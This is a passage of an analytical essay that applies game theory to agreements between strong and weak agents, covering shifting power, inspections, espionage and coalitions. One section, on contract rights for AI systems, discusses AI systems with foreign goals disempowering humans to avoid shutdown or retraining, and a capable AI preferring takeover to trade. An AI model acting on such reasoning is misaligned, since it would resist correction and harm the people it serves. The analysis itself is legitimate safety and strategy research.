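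These results suggest that W would do better to withdraw trade than to impose a fine, since S might respond with a fine of its own. They are limited evidence about an S that could take over, because W couldn't opt out once S controlled it. Bone and colleagues let players sit out any round so that strong players couldn't coerce weak ones, and weak players with a strong partner sat out 19 percent of rounds.

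### When power is shifting

The patience formula assumes that the figures stay the same from one period to the next. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war is costly and some settlement would usually leave both sides better off. One of his answers is that a state whose power is growing can't commit itself to treating the other side with restraint later. The declining state may therefore attack while it still can, even though the rising state has done nothing wrong and sincerely wants to promise restraint.

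*War as a Commitment Problem* (Robert Powell, 2006) shows that several explanations for war share this mechanism, and gives a condition for it. The declining side attacks when the coming shift in power is larger than the surplus from peace. The shift is the increase in what the rising side can secure for itself, and the surplus is what the two sides would share beyond what each could get by fighting today.

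For example, suppose W is about to become the stronger of the two. If S takes control now, it can keep it permanently, getting 22 in every period while W gets 1. If S waits, W will be strong enough from the next period on to insist on 21 of the 36 from trade, leaving S with 15. Suppose also that both have a patience of 0.8, so a constant payoff forever is worth five times its value in one period.

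1. Peace is worth 36 × 5 = 180 to the two together.
2. Control now is worth 110 to S and 5 to W. Peace therefore creates a surplus of 180 − 115 = 65.
3. From the next period W can secure 21 × 5 = 105, which is worth 84 today. That is a shift of 84 − 5 = 79.
4. The shift is larger than the surplus, so W can't offer enough to stop S. Even if W gave S the entire 36 this period, S would get 36 plus 60 from the later periods, or 96, which is less than 110.

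Both would gain if W could bind itself to give S 23 in every period. S would get 115 instead of 110, and W would get 65 instead of 5. But S knows that once W is strong, W will prefer to keep 21.

Patience has the opposite effect here from before. An S with patience below two-thirds would accept a big enough payment today despite its coming decline. A more patient S attacks, because it gives more weight to the periods when W will have the advantage. So whether patience protects W depends on whether W is growing.

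A slower shift gives W more to bargain with. Suppose W's rise takes two periods instead of one, and that halfway through S could still secure 19 in every period by attacking, worth 95. W could then give S 35 of the 36, which together with the 60 S expects from later periods would leave it no reason to attack. S can therefore count on 95 from the next period onward, which is worth 76 today, so W can prevent an attack now by giving S 34. W keeps only 2 in the first period and 1 in the second, but gets 21 in each period after that. W should therefore sometimes slow its own growth, if it can do so credibly.

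Another remedy is to give S something that W can't take back once it is strong. If S held land or shares that guaranteed it 21.75 in every later period, then trade on even terms this period would be enough to keep the peace. W would keep 14.25 in each later period, far better than the 1 it would get under control. The problem is finding an asset that S can keep when W is stronger.

Power can also shift the other way, when W is strong for the moment and S is about to recover. *Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Meng, Paine and Powell, 2023) describes a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which a rich elite faces occasional threats of revolution. The elite can promise generous redistribution while the poor are in the streets, but it has no reason to continue once they go home. Extending the vote is more credible because it lets the poor set policy even when they can't threaten a revolt.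 W should likewise use a moment of strength to get something that will still protect it when it is weak.

### Sharing power so that breaking the agreement is costly

Meng and colleagues distinguish sharing spoils from sharing power. A ruler who hands out well-paid jobs in return for political quiet can usually take them back. They say this of the bargain between rulers and citizens in many oil-rich Arab states. To count as power-sharing, a deal must also shift power so that the ruler would lose something by breaking it. In the running example, if S gives W 3 a period, it is only sharing spoils. The deal goes beyond that if S also lets W hold the keys to a harbour that S needs.

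S could give W a say through institutions, such as a joint council that controls part of the budget. This deters S from breaking the agreement only if S would find it hard to abolish the council. Meng and colleagues call this a Catch-22, because where institutions are weak, S can't use them to make its promise believable. After Sudan's change of regime in 2019, for example, the military promised elections within 39 months, but nothing constrained it enough to make the promise credible. Where institutions are strong, a small concession may grow until S has given away much more than it intended, and S may refuse to make any concession if it foresees this.

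Where institutions are weak, W may need weapons. Rebels are often reluctant to disarm under a peace treaty because the government can break its word once they have. But weapons that deter S may also let W attack. Iraq's Kurds had their own militia, which could fight back if the central government broke its autonomy deals with them. When wars with the United States weakened that government in 1991 and 2003, the same militia helped the Kurdish region break away in practice.

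To put rough numbers on this trade-off, suppose S arms a W that couldn't previously resist. On even terms, the patience S needs to keep the agreement falls from 0.875 to 0.7. But suppose the arms also let W make a surprise seizure of its own, which would give it 25 instead of 13 for one period, then 10 per period after the two separate. W then needs a patience of 12/15, or 0.8, to keep the agreement. If both have a patience of 0.85, arming W turns a deal that S would have broken into one that both will keep. If both have a patience of 0.75, arming W stops S from breaking the deal, but W breaks it instead.

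Meng and colleagues give three conditions for a ruler to share power. The other side must be able to punish a ruler who refuses, it must be willing to hold back if the ruler agrees, and the ruler must prefer the reduced position to the alternative. S has most reason to doubt the second condition. Purely defensive power would avoid this problem, and W's wall is close to purely defensive, but Meng and colleagues think few arrangements strengthen the ruler's promise without giving the other side a means of attack.

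### Contract rights for AI systems

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this reasoning to future AI systems that can make long-term plans and whose goals people don't share. They argue that by default, people and such systems would be in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. People would want to shut down or retrain the systems, and the systems would want to disempower people first.

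Salib and Goldstein propose giving these systems the basic rights that private law already gives corporations, namely to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. They think a right not to suffer needless harm, like the protection some animals have, would do little for human safety. Contract and property rights would let the two sides make a long series of small trades that benefit both, and either side would lose all the later trades by attacking. In the patience formula, these rights raise C, what each side gets from peace.

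I find this convincing for a period when neither side could easily take over the other, but the proposal may not survive a shift in power. At first people are in S's position, because they run the courts and can repeal the rights. If the systems become much more capable, they take over S's position, and people then depend on the systems' willingness to keep respecting human property. People who expect this have the declining state's motive to act early. The rights could strengthen that motive, because property is a form of power, and a system that can earn and save may gain power faster. This is the same difficulty as with the Kurdish militia.

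Trade benefits both sides even when one is better at everything, because the better side gains by concentrating on what it does best. By this principle, known in economics as comparative advantage, a very capable system could do better by trading with people than by having nothing to do with them. But the system would be choosing between trade and control. If it could easily take over people's land, energy and computers and use them better than people do, it would be in the position of S with Hume's creatures, where control gives 29 and trade gives 23.

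## Deciding how much each agent may watch the other

Neither agent can respond to a breach it doesn't notice, so W and S each need to see some of what the other does. But by watching, an agent also learns what it could take from the other and gets better at predicting what the other will do next. Both kinds of knowledge can help or harm either agent, so an inspection that would catch every breach may still be a bad idea.

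### How likely W must be to discover a breach

The patience threshold applies when W notices a breach straight away, as it would notice a seizure. S could also cheat in ways W might miss, such as delivering less than the agreed weight. Let D now be what S gets in a period of hidden cheating, and let q be the chance that W discovers the cheating by the end of that period. If W does, S gets P instead of C in every later period.

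One period of cheating gains S an extra D − C. With probability q it also costs S the difference C − P in every later period, which is worth δ(C − P) / (1 − δ) today. S therefore has no reason to cheat when

q ≥ (1 − δ)(D − C) / (δ(C − P)).

Suppose that δ is 0.9, that the two trade on even terms, and that S gains 2 in each period by cheating. If W would resist control, P is 20 and W needs a q of about 0.07. At that q, S could expect to cheat for about 13 periods before W caught it and still not come out ahead. If W can't resist, P is 22 and W needs a q of about 0.22, three times as high.

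S can do the same calculation for a W that might cheat. The table assumes that W would also gain 2 in each period.

| Who might cheat | Chance of discovery needed if W would resist | Chance needed if W can't resist |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| W | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the weak agent (W) can't resist, it loses 12 in every later period once the strong agent (S) catches it cheating and takes control, so S hardly needs to watch W. S loses only 1 per period if W catches it cheating, so W has to watch S about twelve times as closely. A strong agent that insists on equal inspection rights is therefore asking for far more than it needs.

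Discovery deters S only if W acts on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), in a paper sceptical of arms control, complains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on violations for fear of damaging the process, and that it keeps honouring agreements long after its opponents have stopped. W has a stronger reason not to act. If S's hidden gain of 2 comes out of W's share, W still gets 11 while S cheats, but would get 10 if it ended the trade, and 1 if S responded by taking control. If S expects W to act on only half of the breaches W discovers, the thresholds for S double to 0.15 and 0.44.

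A W that would resist control could make its response easier to carry out by stopping trade for five periods instead of permanently. W would give up 1 in each of those periods and gain 2 in each later one, provided S went back to honest trade. Because this threat is milder, W would need a 0.18 chance of discovering each breach instead of 0.07.

Knowing too much can also make it harder for W to commit to its threats. *Arm's Length Relationships* (Crémer, 1995) considers a principal, who relies on an agent to do a job. If the principal can learn about the agent's performance more easily, its threats may become less credible, because nobody believes that it will refuse to renegotiate. The agent then has less reason to perform well. If W can see that a delivery was short because of a flood, W will probably forgive S, and S has less reason to build its warehouse on higher ground. If W only weighs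 the sacks, it doesn't learn about the flood and so has no such reason to forgive S. *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard* (Crémer, 2010) adds that cutting the flow of information can strengthen an agent's incentive to reveal what it privately knows.

### What the watcher finds out it could take

Surveillance can make S less trustworthy without changing what S wants. If S has a patience of 0.8 and W can't resist, S will keep an agreement on even terms as long as W leaves only 5 within reach. If S's informers find out where W stores the other 5, the patience S needs to keep the agreement rises from 0.67 to 0.875, so S will break it. W won't trade with S if S has informers in W's storehouses, so S would be better off without them even if they worked for free.

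Exposure also affects what W builds. Economists call it hold-up when one side pays for an investment and the other then bargains for a share of the return without having shared the cost. Suppose W can spend 5 on a mill that adds 8 to its output. If S sees W build the mill, it can demand half of the 8. W has already spent the 5, so it gives in and ends up with 4 − 5 = −1. W can predict this, so it doesn't build the mill.

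Now suppose S can't see the mill and gets only what reaches it through ordinary trade, say a quarter of the 8. W gains 6 − 5 = 1 by building, and S gains 2 by not knowing about the mill. Once the mill is standing, though, S would rather look, because it could then take 4. To get W to build, S has to make its ignorance hard to undo, perhaps by letting W decide who may enter the valley. If W thinks S will still find out with probability s, it expects to gain 1 − 2s, so it will build as long as s is below one-half.

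Gul (2001), in *Unobservable Investment and the Hold-Up Problem*, studies a buyer who can invest to make a product more valuable to itself before bargaining with the seller. Gul shows that the buyer will invest efficiently if the seller can't see the investment, makes all the offers, and can make a new offer soon after each refusal. Roughly, a buyer who has invested can pretend it hasn't, and the seller would rather lower its price than lose the sale. Hiding the investment isn't enough if the seller can make only one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the simplest version of that case, the buyer gains nothing and the chance to invest adds nothing to the two sides' combined gain.

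In Gul's result, the seller gets the whole surplus even with repeated offers, and the buyer just recovers what it spent. W gains 1 from its mill because the example assumes that S gets only a quarter of the return through trade. If S could set its own prices, W might only break even.

Secrecy isn't always necessary or the best policy. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup*, find that hold-up need not reduce investment if both sides are patient enough. Halac finds that when firms invest and then rely on informal agreements with their workers, the best way to control information depends on the incentive contracts and each side's bargaining power. But a W that must invest before bargaining with a much stronger party has good reason to hide its returns.

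### When it helps to be predictable

A spy who learns W's plans, rather than its possessions, may benefit W, in which case W should want the spy to be competent. Suppose there is no trade, W has committed itself to resisting, and S has a reliable spy in W's command. The spy reports the commitment, so S does not attack, and W gets 10 instead of 1.

Matsui (1989), in *Information leakage forces cooperation*, studied repeated games in which a player has a small chance of learning the other's plan and revising its own. According to Barrachina Monfort (2012), in *Theoretical Models of Industrial Espionage*, Matsui found that if only one player can spy, every equilibrium is efficient, however small the chance of spying. If both can spy, the result holds only when that chance is small enough.

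A leaked plan can contain an offer. W could plan to trade if S makes some unusual opening move, and otherwise to behave exactly as before. Only an S that had seen the plan would know about the move, so W risks little by including the offer. This would rule out permanent control, which the folk theorem allows and which wastes 13 of the 36 available in total payoff. It wouldn't protect W's share, since a split of 35 for S and 1 for W is also efficient.

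Solan and Yariv (2004), in *Games with espionage*, let one player buy imperfect information about the other's decision before play begins. In games where each side has two options, the price usually affects only whether the spy buys information, not how much. The spy then treats the information as certain, even though it may be wrong. Solan and Yariv also analyse a chain store that threatens a price war to scare off a newcomer. They find that spying happens only when letting the chain visibly commit itself before the newcomer moves would change the outcome. Wang (2024), in *Strategically Acting on Information*, explains that spying here lets the spy respond to what it learns, but also lets a target that knows about the spying commit itself and gain the advantage of moving first.

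Which effect is larger may depend on whether the target knows how accurate the spying is. Barrachina Monfort models a monopolist that might expand its capacity to keep a newcomer out, and a newcomer that spies to find out whether it has. If both know how accurate the spying is, and it is accurate enough, the newcomer gains nothing from it. The monopolist gains most when the spying is perfect, and should even be willing to pay for it. If only the newcomer knows the accuracy, the monopolist would rather have no spying at all, and the newcomer gains more as accuracy rises. W may therefore fear an observer whose access it has to guess at, even if it would welcome one that sees the same things and whose access it knows.

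Secret knowledge is also hard to use without revealing that you have it. After the Allies broke the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, they had to choose which messages to act on, because the Germans would have become suspicious if too many of their attacks had failed. In Wang's model, the target leaves for good once it thinks the spy guesses right too often. A patient spy deliberately guesses wrong often enough that the target never leaves. An impatient spy uses its knowledge until the target leaves, and some spies of intermediate patience guess wrong a few times first so that they can gain a little more before that happens.

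How patient the spy must be to hold back forever depends on how suspicious the target is. By Wang's formula, the spy's patience must be above about 0.75 if the target tolerates being right one time in three, and above about 0.93 if the target tolerates only one time in ten. A suspicious W therefore loses less to a patient S, but gives a less patient S a reason to use everything at once. Wang's target follows a fixed rule and would miss a telltale pattern of several failures followed by a success, which Wang acknowledges as a major limitation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) describe a related cycle. While the spy holds back, the target grows less suspicious and becomes more likely to send truthful messages, which makes acting boldly more tempting for the spy.

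### Simulating the other side

If an agent is a computer program, another agent may be able to run a copy of it and see what it does. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) analyses games in which one player can pay to learn the other's exact choice this way. In one example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is considering an AI assistant from a company called Bobble. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it isn't, Bobble takes the savings and all the profit, $150,000 in total. If Alice can't simulate the assistant, she expects Bobble to cheat and keeps her money at home.

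If Alice can spend $7,000 to test the program in advance, there is a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7 percent of the time and Alice tests the program five times in six, otherwise trusting it blindly. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, so both are better off. If the test became cheaper, Bobble would cheat less, but Alice wouldn't test more often. Her testing already keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and honesty, while Bobble's rate of cheating has to make the test just worth its price. At $3,000 a test, Bobble would cheat 3 percent of the time.

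Simulation can also destroy cooperation. In another example from the same paper, two partners can start a business that gives each of them a payoff of 100. One partner then puts its profit in an account with a four-letter password, and the other can try to guess it. A correct guess raises the guesser's payoff to 200 and leaves the owner with −10, but a wrong guess sends the guesser to jail. There are 456,976 possible passwords, so without simulation nobody guesses and the business goes ahead. If the guesser could cheaply simulate the owner choosing a password, it would steal the money, so the owner would never agree to the business. Both would therefore be better off if simulation were too expensive.

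Alice's gain depends on predicting exactly what the program will do. Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues (2024), in *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation*, suppose that the simulator learns only how likely each action is. In their version, honest dealing gives each side $20,000, and cheating costs Alice her $100,000. Bob can supply a robot that is honest about 83 percent of the time, because once Alice has paid for the test, she would still just about break even by trusting it. But she can't recover the cost of the test, so she stops testing, and the outcome is the same as if no test were available.

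Kovařík and colleagues find that the test becomes useful again if Alice can also trust the robot with part of her money, which gives her a decent alternative when the robot isn't honest enough. They also find this weaker kind of simulation can be better than exact prediction where cooperation depends on privacy. For example, a partner who learns only that the owner picks passwords at random can't steal anything. W could apply both ideas to S by leaving only a little within reach until it has tested S, and by telling S its general policy while choosing its patrol routes at random.

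A stronger agent may also want to limit what it can find out. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the possibility that AI agents could choose not to store new information because ignorance would give them a strategic advantage. If S could show that it keeps no record of W's returns, it would have solved the problem of the mill.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Verification should reveal only breaches, but inspectors inevitably see other things too. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. In their model, one state may secretly arm and another may want to inspect it. Inspections must be thorough enough to deter secret arming, but not reveal so much else that the inspecting state would rather use what it learns to attack or build up its own arms. If deterring secret arming takes more inspection than the inspected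 state can safely allow, the two can't make a deal.

Coe and Vaynman's condition for deterring a secret build-up resembles the threshold for q, but it also accounts for the chance that a state finishes arming before it is caught. The faster a state could arm, and the more it would gain by doing so, the more closely the other state has to watch it. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than a limit of zero because cheating on it would change the balance of power less.

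They also prove that if inspections revealed nothing except breaches, the two sides could always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat. The inspected side would lose nothing by opening up further, so it could keep doing so until cheating was no longer worthwhile. In their model, distrust therefore prevents an agreement only when inspections would also reveal other things the inspected side needs to keep hidden.

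W can work out roughly how much it can safely show. Suppose again that S has a patience of 0.8 and W can't resist. On even terms, S will keep the agreement if a seizure would leave it with no more than 27, which means it could take at most 7 of W's 10. If W already leaves 5 within reach, S's inspectors can safely learn where another 2 are. W can let them check a workshop for weapons if it stands by the harbour, where the 5 are already in plain view, but if it stands next to the granary that holds the rest, one visit could end the agreement.

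Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Iraq's belief that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Without those inspections, other countries couldn't be sure that the programmes had ended, and this uncertainty contributed to the war in 2003. The inspecting side also had reason to worry, because Iraq still hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended.

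Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, and Britain resisted them because they might have revealed its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement of the period covered only large warships, which each side could monitor by espionage. If each side can already see enough by watching the other without permission, they can make an agreement without letting inspectors in, and may reveal less that way.

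How much inspectors need to see depends on which activity is banned. Factories that make the material for nuclear bombs are large and few, so inspectors can check a ban on production by visiting only those. But a state could turn the material into bombs at any of many military bases, so inspectors checking a ban on that step would have to see the bases and whatever else was there. It also depends on how closely a weapon resembles civilian goods. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit without inspections than cyber weapons of similar importance. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so states also have to avoid restricting things they want for peaceful purposes.

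### Verifying and sabotaging AI projects

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose building verification into the chips that run AI systems. A secure processor on each device would let other states check claims about how the chip had been used. In principle, an inspector could then learn whether a state had exceeded an agreed limit without reading everything it had computed.

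Aarne and Petrie model two powers that have such an agreement and could each try to cheat. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each of them and winning an unrestricted AI race is worth U, while losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth nothing. If x is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first to cheat would win a race that doesn't, both will keep the agreement when

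U × (1 − x) × p < 1.

If U is 1.5 and x is 0.1, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheat's chance of winning is above 0.74. Quick detection keeps that chance close to one-half, because the other side can respond before the cheat gets far ahead. The threshold depends heavily on U, the value of winning, and drops to 0.56 if U is 2. Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably prefer defeat by a rival to a catastrophe. If losing were worth 0.3 instead of nothing, and U were still 1.5, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

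The agreement is harder to start if one power is already ahead. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from the race, so the other side would have to offer it concessions worth at least 0.08. The leader would join without concessions if it estimated the chance of catastrophe at above about 17 percent.

Rivals could spy on each other's AI projects and sabotage any that looked like a bid for dominance, instead of agreeing to inspections. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence along these lines in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. A state that expected its rivals to discover and sabotage such a bid would have less reason to make one.

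Deterring a project takes much better detection than enforcing a trade agreement if the project's success may leave nobody able to punish it afterwards. Suppose a successful project would be worth 20, costs 4 to attempt, and yields nothing if rivals sabotage it. To deter the attempt, rivals need a better than 80 percent chance of stopping it. If sabotage also did other damage worth 10, 53 percent would be enough. But rivals with poor information will sometimes attack a state that has done nothing. If an innocent state faced a 30 percent risk of the same damage, it would gain less by staying innocent, and the threshold would rise to 63 percent.

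Coe and Vaynman's argument gives a reason to doubt that rivals could see well enough. A data centre is large, but one training a dangerous system may look much like one doing ordinary business. To tell them apart, rivals would probably need informers or access to the computers, and the same access would help them steal or destroy the work. The target would then have a strong reason to hide more. The threat of sabotage may also be one-sided. If S can reach W's data centres but W can't reach S's, sabotage deters only W, and S can use it to keep W weak.

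Aarne and Petrie expect national intelligence agencies to keep spying alongside agreed verification, looking for secret data centres and unregistered chips that inspections of known sites would miss. In their scheme, this espionage supports an agreement whose limits both sides know, so a state that keeps to those limits has some idea of how to avoid retaliation.

### Choosing what to inspect, who inspects and what stays private

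Agents that want to agree on inspections could proceed as follows.

1. List the breaches that matter and find the value of q that would deter each one, separately for each side. If the answer is above 1, no inspection can deter the breach, and the agreement has to reduce what the cheat would gain.
2. For each breach, look for evidence that the cheat can't avoid leaving and that lies far from any secrets. W can catch short deliveries by weighing sacks at the border, so it has no need to enter S's granaries.
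3. Choose at random what to check, and check more if a breach could be concentrated in one place. In Aarne and Petrie's scheme, testers examine one finished device in a thousand, which gives them a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones. If S had to spread its cheating over 20 shipments, W could reach a q of 0.22 by weighing one shipment in 80. If S could do it all in one shipment, W would have to weigh more than one in five.
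4. Work out what else the inspectors might learn, and repeat the patience calculation with whatever that would add to a seizure. If the stronger side would no longer keep the agreement, inspect something else or let the inspectors report only whether the other side is within the limit.
5. Choose inspectors who can't easily exploit what they see. S shouldn't send the officers who would plan an invasion. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping representatives of each bloc at chip factories, and letting each bloc design the sealed casing for the other's chips, since it then wants the casing to be hard to open.
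6. Keep private the location of stores, the returns on new investments, the worst terms one would accept, and anything that works only because it is unpredictable, such as a password. Reveal commitments that deter the other side only if it knows about them, such as W's preparations to resist.
7. Agree in advance on a response that the injured side would actually be willing to carry out, such as a suspension of trade for a fixed number of periods.

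S may object that these steps let W check S far more closely than S may check W. W could then offer S equal access to the border scales, where S would learn nothing new, and still keep S out of the granary.

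## Checking what other agents would do once one is subdued

If S takes over W, the agents around them learn how S treats a partner it can overpower. They can help W, stand aside or join in. Hobbes's reply to the Foole, that nobody would knowingly accept a cheat as an ally, seems too hopeful, since an agent that expects a share of the loot may join S anyway. But a weak ally has to consider what S will do once W is gone. If S would turn on it next, it should refuse to join, and W may then be much safer than its own strength could make it.

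### The fear of being next

*Coalition Formation in Nondemocracies* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2007) studies groups in which nobody can make a binding promise. Each agent has a fixed amount of power. Any coalition with more than half of the group's power can remove everyone else, taking away their power and their share of the group's resources. The survivors can then do the same to one another. Once the removals stop, the remaining agents divide the resources in proportion to their power.

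Suppose three agents have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and call them Three, Four and Five. None has more than half of the total of 12, but any two together do. Three and Four could therefore remove Five and divide its share. Four would then have more than half of the power, so it would remove Three. Three foresees this and refuses. Three would refuse an offer from Five for the same reason, and so would Four. No pair forms, and all three survive, although none of them cares what happens to the others.

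The general rule is that a coalition lasts if no smaller coalition inside it has the power to take over and would itself last. Acemoglu and colleagues call such a coalition self-enforcing. Because the definition refers to itself, one has to apply it from the bottom up:

- A single agent always lasts.
- A pair doesn't last, because the stronger agent removes the weaker one, unless their powers are exactly equal.
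- Three unequal agents last if none of them outweighs the other two.
- Four unequal agents last if none of them outweighs the other three, and no three of them would last and also outweigh the fourth.

Under this rule, S and W never form a lasting coalition by themselves, so W needs at least one other agent nearby. The model also leaves out most of S's earlier reasons to hold back, such as trade and the cost of guards. In the model, removing an agent uses no resources and leaves just as much to divide. Only fear of the next removal keeps Three, Four and Five together.

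### Strength doesn't decide who is safe

This protection is uneven, and it doesn't always favour the strong or the weak.

| Powers | Result |
|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | All three stay |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | Three, Four and Five remove Ten |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | Four, Seven and Ten remove Two |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five stay |

Ten is the strongest agent in the second row, but the other three have 12 between them and would be safe from one another afterwards, so they can safely remove it. In the third row, Two, Four and Seven also have enough power to remove Ten, but they don't, because Seven would then outweigh Two and Four together. Instead, Four, Seven and Ten remove Two. They would be safe from one another afterwards, because Ten doesn't outweigh Four and Seven together. In the last row, the four weaker agents have 22 against Twenty's 20, but Ten won't help remove Twenty because the other three would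 then remove Ten. Twenty can't recruit anyone either, because once any of the others was removed, it would outweigh the rest combined.

An agent is in danger when the others could remove it and would be safe from one another without it. Being harmless does not make W safe. Two threatens nobody, but the others still remove it because they gain by dividing its share.

Sometimes several coalitions could take over and last. *Rational expectations and farsighted stability* (Dutta and Vohra, 2017) gives an example with four agents of powers 2, 4, 6 and 8, in which three different groups of three could do this. Members share in proportion to their power, so each does best in the group with the least total power. The agents with powers 2, 4 and 6 have the lowest total, 12, so they form the coalition and exclude the agent with power 8.

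A strong agent may therefore gain by becoming weaker. In the second row of the table, Ten ends up with nothing. If it could permanently cut its power to 4.5, the weakest lasting coalition would be the agents with 3, 4 and 4.5, and Five would end up with nothing instead. The former Ten would get 39 percent of the total. So S may have reason to disarm partly even if no single W could threaten it, provided the others can see that it won't rearm.

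Rules that make removal harder can also hurt the weakest agent. Suppose a coalition needed more than two-thirds of the power to remove anyone. If only Four and Five remained, Five would have 56 percent of the power, too little to remove Four. Together they have 75 percent of the power among the three agents, so they would remove Three. A binding promise between Four and Five to spare each other would have the same effect.

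### Losing or adding one member

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that a lasting coalition stops being one if it gains or loses a single member, provided that a bare majority is enough and no two coalitions have exactly equal power.

The proof starts with two separate groups, each of which would last by itself. If they merged, the stronger one could remove the other and then carry on safely, so the merged group can't last. A single agent counts as a group that lasts, so adding a newcomer to any lasting coalition puts somebody at risk. Losing a member does too, because if the smaller coalition could last, adding the lost member back would produce a coalition that couldn't, but the original coalition did last.

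In the group with powers of 3, 4, 5, 10 and 20, losing even Three leaves the other weak agents with a combined power of 19, and Twenty then rules alone. Four, Five and Ten should therefore all be willing to give something up to keep Three alive. If Twenty dies, Three, Four and Five can safely remove Ten. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses these figures to illustrate the Soviet succession in 1953, with Stalin as Twenty and his security chief, Beria, as Ten. After Stalin died, Khrushchev, Malenkov and Bulganin removed Beria. The illustration fits later events less well. Khrushchev has the least power in it, yet he had pushed out the other two by 1958. The model treats power as fixed, and his was clearly growing.

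Tiny differences in strength can matter too. According to Egorov and Sonin, a group of almost equal agents lasts if it has 1, 3, 7 or 15 members, and so on. If the agents are exactly equal and a tie isn't enough to remove anyone, the sizes that last are 1, 2, 4 and 8. Three almost equal agents are safe because if two of them removed the third, the stronger of the two could then remove the other. If the three are exactly equal, any two could remove the third, and neither could then remove the other. Nobody can measure power that finely, so W would be unwise to rely on an argument that depends on such small differences.

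### When taking makes the taker stronger

In the model above, a removed agent's power disappears. But if S took over W, it would probably keep W's stores and use them against the next agent. *Pillage and property* (Jordan 2006) studies a world in which any coalition can rob any less powerful one without spending or risking anything. In one version, a coalition's power is its total wealth.

The core and the stable set are two ways to define stability. A coalition has an objection to a division if it can make a change that leaves all its members better off. The core is the set of divisions to which no coalition has an objection. A stable set, an idea from von Neumann and Morgenstern, is a set of divisions in which no division allows an objection that leads to another in the set, and every division outside the set allows an objection that leads into it. One can therefore check whether a division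 is in the core without knowing which others are, but whether it belongs to a stable set depends on which others do.

When wealth is power, the core contains only divisions in which one agent owns everything or two agents own half each. From any other division, some coalition can gain by robbing a poorer one.

Suppose S has 20 units of wealth and faces W and a second weak agent, V, who have 10 each. Their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, as in Jordan's own example. S can rob W if V stays out of it, because 0.5 is more than 0.25. S would then have 0.75 and could take everything from V too. If V foresees this, it joins W's defence. W and V together have 0.5, the same as S, and S can rob only a weaker coalition, so the unequal division survives.

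Jordan proves that there is only one stable set when wealth is power and agents act on shared expectations in this way. It contains every division in which each share is zero, one, a half, a quarter, an eighth or a further halving. With three agents, this means that one agent owns everything, two own half each, or one owns half and the others a quarter each. The last division leaves little room for error, because if S had 21 instead of 20, W and V couldn't stop it even together.

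Dutta and Vohra argue that V's expectations about what S might do next shouldn't affect whether S is strong enough to rob W. V neither gains nor loses from the first robbery, so they count V as neutral. They then judge each move by the division the agents finally reach, which gives what they call a farsighted stable set. The division into one half and two quarters is no longer in the set, because S can rob W and then V. The only farsighted stable set is the core, which consists of the divisions where one agent owns everything or two agents own half each.

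The two results differ because of what V can do before it is attacked. V's foresight doesn't help W if V's army is on the wrong side of a mountain range, or if V's laws forbid it to fight until it is attacked. A defence treaty with troops already in place would bring W and V closer to Jordan's case.

An agent with nothing to lose can upset even an equal split. Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara (2019), in *Asymmetric majority pillage games*, give each agent some strength of its own in addition to its wealth. Suppose agents 1 and 2 own everything and agent 3 owns nothing. Let x be an agent's wealth and v its own strength. For neither owner to fear an attack by the other two, both of these must hold:

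x₁ + v₁ ≥ x₂ + v₂ + v₃

x₂ + v₂ ≥ x₁ + v₁ + v₃

Adding the inequalities gives 0 ≥ 2v₃, so if the third agent can fight at all, one of the owners can recruit it against the other. Kerber and colleagues also find that with three such agents, a stable set often doesn't exist, and that a stable division leaves all three with something only in special cases.

### Four equal owners

With four agents, the outcome can depend on how much two attackers trust each other. Dutta and Vohra consider agents A, B, C and D, who each hold a quarter of the wealth.

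1. A and B can jointly rob D. They then have three-eighths each, and C still has its quarter.
2. If A and B stick together, they can rob C too and finish with half each. Neither can then rob the other, and nobody else has anything.
3. But A could instead rob C alone, because three-eighths is more than a quarter. A would have five-eighths and could rob B next. B could do the same to A if it moved first.

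If everyone expects A and B to stick together, both gain by attacking D, so the equal four-way split doesn't last. If everyone expects one of them to abandon the other for a better deal, the one that would be abandoned refuses to attack D. An attack by three on one fails for a similar reason, because one of the three would lose everything in the next round. D is therefore safer if A and B distrust each other.

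Dutta and Vohra prefer the stricter assumption, under which an agent won't settle for half if it could get everything. They prove that equal divisions among 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on then form a stable set of this kind.

Agents who produce things have more to lose by fighting. In *Stability and efficiency in a model of production and pillage* (Chaturvedi, 2021), coalitions can either use a productive asset or seize it from a weaker coalition. For a wide range of technologies, shared expectations can keep some of the most productive arrangements in place without legal enforcement. In one of the proofs, after any group seizes the asset, all the other agents, including the other raiders, can turn on one raider and leave it worse off than before the raid, so that raider won't join in the first place.

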